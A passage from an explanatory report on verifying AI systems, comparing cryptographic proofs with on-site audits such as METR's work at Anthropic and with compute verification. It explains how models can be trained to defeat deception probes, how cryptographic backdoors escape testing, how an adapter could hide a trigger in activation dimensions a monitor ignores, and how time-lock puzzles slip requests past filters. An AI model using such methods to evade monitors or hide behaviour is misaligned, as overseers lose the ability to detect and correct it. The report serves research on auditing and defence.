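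For this probe, the researchers fed records of Gemini's behaviour through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and read that model's activations rather than those of Gemini, which had acted deceptively. An auditor can do the same without a proof or access to secret weights, but only with text the auditor can see.

Haralambiev (2026) notes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that developers can train models to defeat such detectors.

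### Properties of hidden instructions

A customer may worry that hidden instructions tell a model to favour the provider's own products. If the provider has committed to the instructions, it could prove that they match a text an auditor approved, or that they don't mention a certain company. Song's proofs already search each reply for phrases that mark its end. In principle, a similar search could check the instructions for a forbidden phrase as a stand-in for honesty, with little extra work.

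A search for phrases can't establish what the instructions mean. A provider could avoid the word "favour" and write "mention the strengths of our products first". The proof could include a classifier that judges the meaning, but then it would inherit the classifier's errors.

Training can also make the instructions unnecessary. To create one of their test models, Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions to present the model in a subtly better light than its competitors. They generated replies under these instructions, removed the instructions, and trained the model on the replies. The trained model showed the behaviour without being told to, so a proof about its hidden instructions would not have revealed the problem.

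### Explanations computed as promised

If a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant may have a right to an explanation. The bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest, and it could even explain the decision using a different model from the one that made it. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, describes a working system that lets the bank prove it computed the explanation as promised.

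The system uses LIME, a popular method that varies the applicant's details slightly, runs the model on each variation, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The fit usually gives more importance to variations close to the original. The weights in the sum show how much each detail, such as income, affects the decision in cases close to that applicant's.

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its model and to a random number, and fixes the settings of the method.
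2. For each application, a hash of the random number determines the variations, so the bank can't keep drawing new ones until it gets a convenient explanation.
3. The bank calculates the decision and the explanation.
4. It proves that the committed model produced the decision and the results for all the variations, and that the weighted sum fits those results almost as well as possible.

The bank supplies the finished fit and a second set of numbers that gives a lower limit on the error of any fit. The circuit checks that the error of the bank's fit is close to this limit. This avoids repeating the fitting inside the proof, which would take a lot of work.

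On three standard datasets, a proof for a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check. The system also works for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Language models would be much harder, because the proof has to cover a run of the model on every variation of the prompt. With 300 variations of a 1,000-token prompt, making the proof at FlashProve's speed would take about 45 minutes.

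A correctly computed explanation can still mislead. It describes a simple approximation to the model near one case, and the approximation may be poor. It might also show that an applicant's postcode counted against them without showing that the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its answer. An inference proof can show that the committed model generated the explanation, but not that the explanation describes the computation that led to the answer. Cooney and colleagues give the same warning about the written reasoning of their own models.

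### Backdoors that no test can find

Some deceptive behaviour may be impossible to find by testing. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, gives two results, the first about testers who can run a model but can't see its weights.

1. Assume that secure digital signatures exist. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody else can forge one.
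2. An attacker adds a signature check to a model. If certain inconspicuous details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before.
3. A tester without the key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature, so any feasible series of tests gives the same results as for the clean model.

An honesty test would therefore give both models the same score, and both proofs would be valid.

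The second result concerns testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to certain training methods that generate random features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but tampers with only the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can tell the resulting model from a clean one in a reasonable time.

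A proof that training used random numbers from a public source would block this second attack, because those numbers are the only thing the attacker would otherwise control. It wouldn't stop a developer from choosing harmful training data.

Both results show that someone can deliberately build such backdoors, but not that ordinary training produces them. The second result covers only a limited class of learning methods. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by manipulating training data are not cryptographic.

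*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a backdoor can sometimes be neutralised without being found. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 modulo 101, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for the input 7. The user picks a random number, such as 50, and asks for the answers for 57 (7 + 50) and 50 instead. These are 70 and 49, and their difference is 21, the right answer for 7. The user never sends the model the input that triggers the backdoor. This works because the correct function has a simple structure, which honest conversation lacks.

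*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) takes another approach. The developer builds an adapter, a small addition to the weights of a public model, so that one kind of hidden channel can't exist, and then proves it. A safety monitor checks the model's activations in only some directions. On GPT-2, one such monitor misses 640 of the 768 dimensions. If the adapter can read those dimensions, the monitor would not detect a trigger there.

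The proof shows that the adapter reads only what the monitor reads. For example, if the monitor reads the first two of three values, x₁ and x₂, an adapter that uses 4x₁ + 5x₂ passes. An adapter that uses 4x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ fails, because no calculation on x₁ and x₂ alone can produce it. In general, the developer proves in zero knowledge that the adapter's input matrix A equals CM, where M is the monitor's public matrix and C is a secret matrix. Proofs took 6.4 to 48 seconds to make and less than 0.35 seconds to check.

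This doesn't contradict the results on undetectable backdoors, because it isn't meant to distinguish clean models from bad ones. It excludes only channels that the declared monitor can't observe, and it relies on the assumption that the monitor measures the right things. A single deception probe would be a poor monitor here, because the adapter could then read only one number per token.

### Limits of filtering

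Providers often put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that no such filter can protect every model. One version of the argument rests on three premises.

1. The filter is separate from the model and has less computing power.
2. Time-lock puzzles exist. These hide a message so that recovering it takes a set number of computing steps, which nobody can speed up by using more machines.
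3. The model can solve a puzzle and act on the message inside.

An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The filter lacks the computing power to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, but the model can solve it and respond. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering the model's output is infeasible.

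The first premise no longer holds if the provider gives the filter as much computing power as the model, which would be expensive. The provider can also inspect the model's activations, which may reveal the request once the model has solved the puzzle. The result is therefore evidence against text-only filters and gives some support to detectors that read activations, though it doesn't show that those detectors work. The third premise may not hold for a simple chatbot, but an agent that can run programs could probably satisfy it.

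*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a limit, independent of cryptography, on guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no guardrail can block every program with the property and allow all the others. A list of forbidden programs always misses some, because infinitely many programs have the property.

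In practice, a guardrail can block every program that comes without a proof of safety, though it will also block many harmless ones. The theorem also covers all possible programs with no limit on running time, whereas a proof of a detector's output concerns a single run of fixed length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a proof, but the detector may still have missed something.

### Proving that an answer is true

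For some questions, a model can prove that its answer is correct, so the user doesn't need to know whether the model is honest. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to give such proofs. Their example was computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both without a remainder.

Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7, and gives the numbers 2 and −5 as proof. A simple program checks that 7 divides both 91 and 35, and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 also divides the left side of this equation, so it must divide 7 and can't be larger than 7. Training affects how often the model finds a valid proof, but the program accepts only correct answers, however the model was trained and even if it is trying to deceive.

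Machine-checked mathematics works the same way. If a model writes a proof in Lean, a small program checks every step, and the check doesn't depend on the model's motives or weights. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because a model could prove an easier theorem that looks similar.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the idea to tasks where the verifier is a trained model. This could cover more questions, but the guarantee depends on how well the verifier was trained. A zero-knowledge version is also meant to ensure that the verifier learns only the answer, which would make it harder to copy the prover's model by questioning it.

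These methods can prove that a statement is true, but not that the model making it is honest. A model can be honest but mistaken, or it can mislead with true statements, for example by reporting that a fund gained 12 per cent last year and omitting its losses in the previous five years. The methods also need a checking procedure that accepts only correct answers, and nobody has one for questions such as which treatment a patient should choose.

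## Cryptographic proofs compared with surveillance-based audits

In a surveillance-based audit, an inspector directly observes the developer's data, logs, machines or staff and forms a judgement from them. The inspector can start with a question as vague as whether anything at the company looks wrong, whereas a cryptographic proof requires a question expressed as a computation.

- Documents and source code show which model a service is set up to load, which tests the developer ran, and which results it left out of its public reports.
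- User logs show what customers asked and what the model did. They are the best evidence of actual harm and also the most intrusive, because they contain people's medical questions and business plans.
- Staff can explain what the records mean and mention things that no record contains.
- A count of the chips shows how much computing power the company has.
- Network traffic helps to distinguish training from serving customers, because servers that train a model together regularly exchange large updates.
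- Power use shows how hard the machines are working but little about what they are doing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from mid-August to late October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

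Outsiders couldn't have reached this figure from public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models the company hadn't released. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

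The inspectors also had to decide which evidence to believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A zero-knowledge proof could have certified the poll's exact average, but it couldn't have shown that the poll was a poor measure.

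METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Infobae notes that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

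Cryptography could have helped a little. If METR had published a cryptographic commitment to the full report, a congressional committee that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had altered it. Anthropic could also prove that parts of the analysis, such as the growth rate of the test scores, were computed correctly from committed data. But METR's conclusion about the cause of the speed-up was a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, and readers can't assess that judgement without seeing the evidence.

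### Who gets access, and by what right

Anthropic invited in the outside evaluator METR and, since October 2026, has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted text.

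This is the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began at the lowest level by reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

Legal requirements have mostly concerned documents that developers write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish redacted safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who disclose serious risks. The California State Senate contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's approach, where developers send their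 safety plans privately to a government agency.

The EU's AI Act also provides for access to the models themselves. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for access has to state its purpose and reasons, and neither article provides for evaluators who work permanently inside a company.

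*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company uses them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. A White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

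A right of access is of little use without staff to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring government assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with them. It adds that, because there are roughly five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

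### One question, two audits

A regulator could use cryptographic proofs to check whether the model a developer serves to the public is the one that passed its safety test.

1. The developer commits to its weights, receives the test questions and proves its score.
2. Over the following months, volunteers among its customers send the regulator replies they have received, together with their prompts.
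3. The regulator picks 300 of these at random, and the developer proves that each came from the committed weights.

Checking 300 proofs gives about a 95 per cent chance of exposing a developer that used another model for one reply in 100, as with faked test answers. Proofs for 300 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $5 at Solberg's estimated price for a model with 32 billion weights. The regulator doesn't see the weights, and a rival company can check the same proofs if the volunteers agree to publish their conversations.

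The developer has to serve the integer model to all these customers, or honest replies would fail too. The result also doesn't apply to customers who aren't like the volunteers. For example, a developer could serve a different model to its military clients, none of whom would send their conversations to a regulator.

An inspector with a staff account could instead read the software that directs requests to models, hash the weights on some randomly chosen servers and compare the results with a hash from the day of the test. The inspector could also ask the engineers whether any customers get a different version. They might say that requests go to a smaller model at busy times, that one large client has a version without the usual safety filter, or that somebody rewrote the hidden instructions the day after the test. The regulator didn't ask about filters or instructions, but changes to them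 could make the test result irrelevant.

The inspector's finding applies only to the day of the visit. If the developer serves the wrong model on 30 days of the year, an inspector who makes unannounced visits on 10 random days has about a 58 per cent chance of being there on at least one of them. Logs can cover the remaining days, but the developer keeps them. A permanent on-site inspector would do better, though staff who know what the inspector can see may also know what to hide.

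The proofs give stronger evidence on the question as the regulator worded it, and they are much less intrusive. The inspector is more useful if the regulator really wants to know whether the public is getting a service as safe as the tested one. The table compares the approaches more generally.

| | Proofs | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns beyond the answer | The model's architecture, and any prompts and replies under test | Whatever is in view, including unreleased models |
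| Problems nobody thought to ask about | Stay hidden | Can come to light if the inspector recognises them |
| Undeclared activity | Stays hidden unless it contradicts committed records | Can show up in staff interviews, traffic, power use or a count of machines |
| Whom others must trust | The designers of the proof system, and whoever vouches for the commitment | The inspector's competence, independence and discretion |
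| Main cost | Computing power, which rises with the number of tokens proved | Skilled people, whose number rises with the number of companies and sites |

Cryptographic proofs don't always reveal less than audits. FlashProve makes the model's architecture public, which is one of the few things Anthropic withholds from the METR staff in its offices. A developer that considers its architecture its main secret may prefer a confidential audit to a public proof.

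The choice between cryptographic proofs and surveillance-based audits depends on how well the inspector keeps secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But anyone who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor never holds the weights, so nobody can steal them from the auditor.

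In an audit, the reviewer's independence is harder to protect than the developer's secrets. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. CNA reports that experts worry because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. A reviewer who wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism. By contrast, a rival, a foreign government or a hostile journalist can check a cryptographic proof without an invitation, and the developer can influence the outcome only by choosing which statement to prove.

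The best argument for inspections is that inspectors can find problems nobody knew to look for. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, again with new findings. Neither team could have specified these weaknesses beforehand in a statement to be proved, because nobody knew about them. Once a team has described a weakness, a proof could sometimes confirm that a particular fix is in use.

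Inspection is also expensive, and faster chips don't lower the cost. METR raised about $71 million in commitments within six months to pay for its work on several developers and topics. The Anthropic assessment also took a lot of time from two Anthropic specialists, who met frequently with METR's researchers and collected data for them. Small developers couldn't spare such people, and no regulator could send a team to every company that builds a product on a language model. Proofs are easier to extend to thousands of companies because software generates and checks them.

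### Looking for a missing server

Neither audit of the served model would necessarily detect a second model on undisclosed machines. Baker and colleagues, who studied how countries could verify an agreement on AI, divide the task into verifying declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared use, verifiers have to check that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the models have the required properties. Proofs can help with both. For undeclared use, verifiers have to account for all the activity in known data centres and look for hidden ones. That requires evidence from outside the developer's records, and Baker and colleagues describe six ways to get it.

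| Approach | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record, made by the chip, of what it has been running | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that may be untrustworthy, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
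| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing power beyond what the declared work needs | Separate trusted computers have to repeat samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well those involved can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, plans and communications | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

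The approaches are largely independent, and each is meant to be able to verify an agreement by itself once fully developed. A country that wanted to cheat would then have to defeat all of them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect the methods that use chips, taps and sensors to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

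Power meters show both the appeal and the limits of sensors. Suppose the declared work in a data centre should draw 8 megawatts, and the estimate is accurate to within 5 per cent. A reading of 10 megawatts would expose a large undeclared job, but 0.4 megawatts of hidden work could fall within the error. That is enough power for 40 servers with eight chips each, if a server draws 10 kilowatts. Those 320 chips fall below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, thousands of chips running for several months. In a complex 100 times as large, the same 5 per cent could hide 32,000 chips, so a method that works for a small site may be too coarse for the sites that matter most.

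Whether anyone blows the whistle on a secret training run depends largely on how many people know about it. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With five people, it is less than 10 per cent. As AI systems do more of the research, secret projects may need fewer people, so whistleblowing, the easiest approach to introduce today, could become less effective.

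At the May workshop on verification, Baker outlined a proposal based on chips' memory. In such schemes, a verifier fills most of a chip's memory with random numbers and asks for some of them back at unpredictable times. The chip must answer faster than it could fetch the numbers from elsewhere. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that has to hold 70 gigabytes of the verifier's numbers has little room for an undeclared model. The method helps only with chips the verifier knows about, so somebody still has to look for hidden data centres.

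Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. For example, better lie detection would make interviews more informative, but a government could also use it against its critics. Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspections to very large computing sites and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

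### Must privacy and verifiability trade off?

For a fixed question, an inspector can verify more without seeing more. The best-known physical demonstration comes from arms control, where an inspector may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector learn how the warhead is built. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method for doing this.

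1. The inspector obtains a reference warhead, for example by choosing one at random from a deployed missile, where a fake would be of no use to its owner.
2. The owner secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors with the complement of the reference warhead's pattern. If 300 neutrons should pass through at a certain point, the detector there starts at 700.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
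4. A beam of neutrons passes through both. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends at about 1,000, so the readings contain no information about the design.

An object that lets through 400 neutrons at that point would produce a reading of 1,100. The owner could compensate by preloading one set with 600, but would have to guess where the inspector will put that set. As in the square-root protocol, a cheating owner has at most about a one-half chance of passing each round. In 2016, researchers at Princeton tested the method with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

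The inspector learns only whether the objects match, and this privacy doesn't make the answer less certain. But the method doesn't reveal whether the country has another warhead hidden elsewhere. It also requires the reference object to be genuine, just as an inference proof requires someone to vouch for the commitment.

An open-ended search does require giving up some secrecy, because a zero-knowledge proof by definition reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. If two developers each prove that their model scored 98 per cent on a test, and one is also secretly training a dangerous model, a verifier can't tell from the proofs which developer is doing this, because neither proof depends on the secret training. To notice something unexpected, an inspector needs evidence that depends on facts outside the original question, and a zero-knowledge proof withholds that evidence.

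An auditor can reduce the trade-off by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer reveals at most one bit, and 20 well-chosen questions can narrow about a million possible explanations down to one. This would let an auditor follow a suspicion through committed records without reading them. But the developer must have committed to the relevant records beforehand, and the right explanation must be among those the auditor is considering.

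Software could also do the searching. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions AI models that would analyse confidential material and share only aggregate results. Such a model could read every log in a sealed environment and report whether it had found anything suspicious. A one-word report would protect the developer's secrets, but the regulator couldn't tell a real problem from a false alarm. Enough detail for the regulator to act on might disclose the secrets. This trade-off arises whenever information leaves the sealed environment, as it did when Anthropic edited METR's report.

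### Inspectors outside, proofs inside

Inspectors can provide the true inputs and complete list of machines that a proof needs, and proofs can let inspectors examine confidential records without reading them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that combines the two for rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya assumes that each side would cheat if it could do so unnoticed and would try to steal the other's secrets.

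1. Network taps on the servers copy the traffic and hash it. The inspecting side receives only the signed hashes, and the owner of the data centre keeps the original data.
2. The inspecting side picks random records and asks for an examination.
3. The owner loads these records into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection, where the hashes confirm that nobody has altered them.
4. The computers repeat the recorded work, check it against the agreed rules and release a short result in an agreed format.

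Neither side would trust the other's chips, so both would supply processors to repeat critical computations and compare the results. Guards would watch who enters the building and which devices they touch, check the taps' cables, and install sensors for radio signals or sounds that could carry data out. Once zero-knowledge proofs are practical enough, they could replace the sealed computers. The taps, guards and sensors would remain, because a proof about recorded traffic doesn't show that the recording is complete.

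Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify every run of a model. Totals, such as the computing power used in training, are not enough because the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. Such work can't be distinguished from legitimate use by total computing power. Identifying it requires the model's input and output text, so the design depends on examining user conversations without letting the inspecting side read them.

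The design also relies on deterrence, as do spot checks on a provider that wants to save money. A state that wants to stay undetected has to evade every random check. This argument is weaker against a state that expects a decisive advantage from one secret project, or that doesn't much mind being caught.

Nobody has built the complete system, so its installation time and cost are design targets rather than measurements. The goal is to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft, invites specialists to find its mistakes, and describes its account of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

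Participants at the workshop also expected to combine methods. A state could manipulate attestation from chips in its own buildings more easily, in some ways, than measurements from outside. Power meters give only a rough picture, which makes them more acceptable to companies worried about secrets. Proving which version of a model is running seemed the most practical place to start, partly because developers themselves want that evidence to detect tampering by insiders.

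A domestic regulator could manage with much less than this. Inspectors could visit occasionally to list the machines that serve customers, confirm that the commitment belongs to the tested model and talk to staff. Between visits, they could check the proofs for randomly chosen replies to see whether the developer had switched models. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly treat proofs as evidence for auditors to assess, and leave the decision about compliance to people.

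People are also necessary when a check fails. A hash that doesn't match could mean cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. False alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the inspecting side treats every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat can blame the hardware if every excuse is accepted. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on steps that disclose progressively more information until they know the cause.
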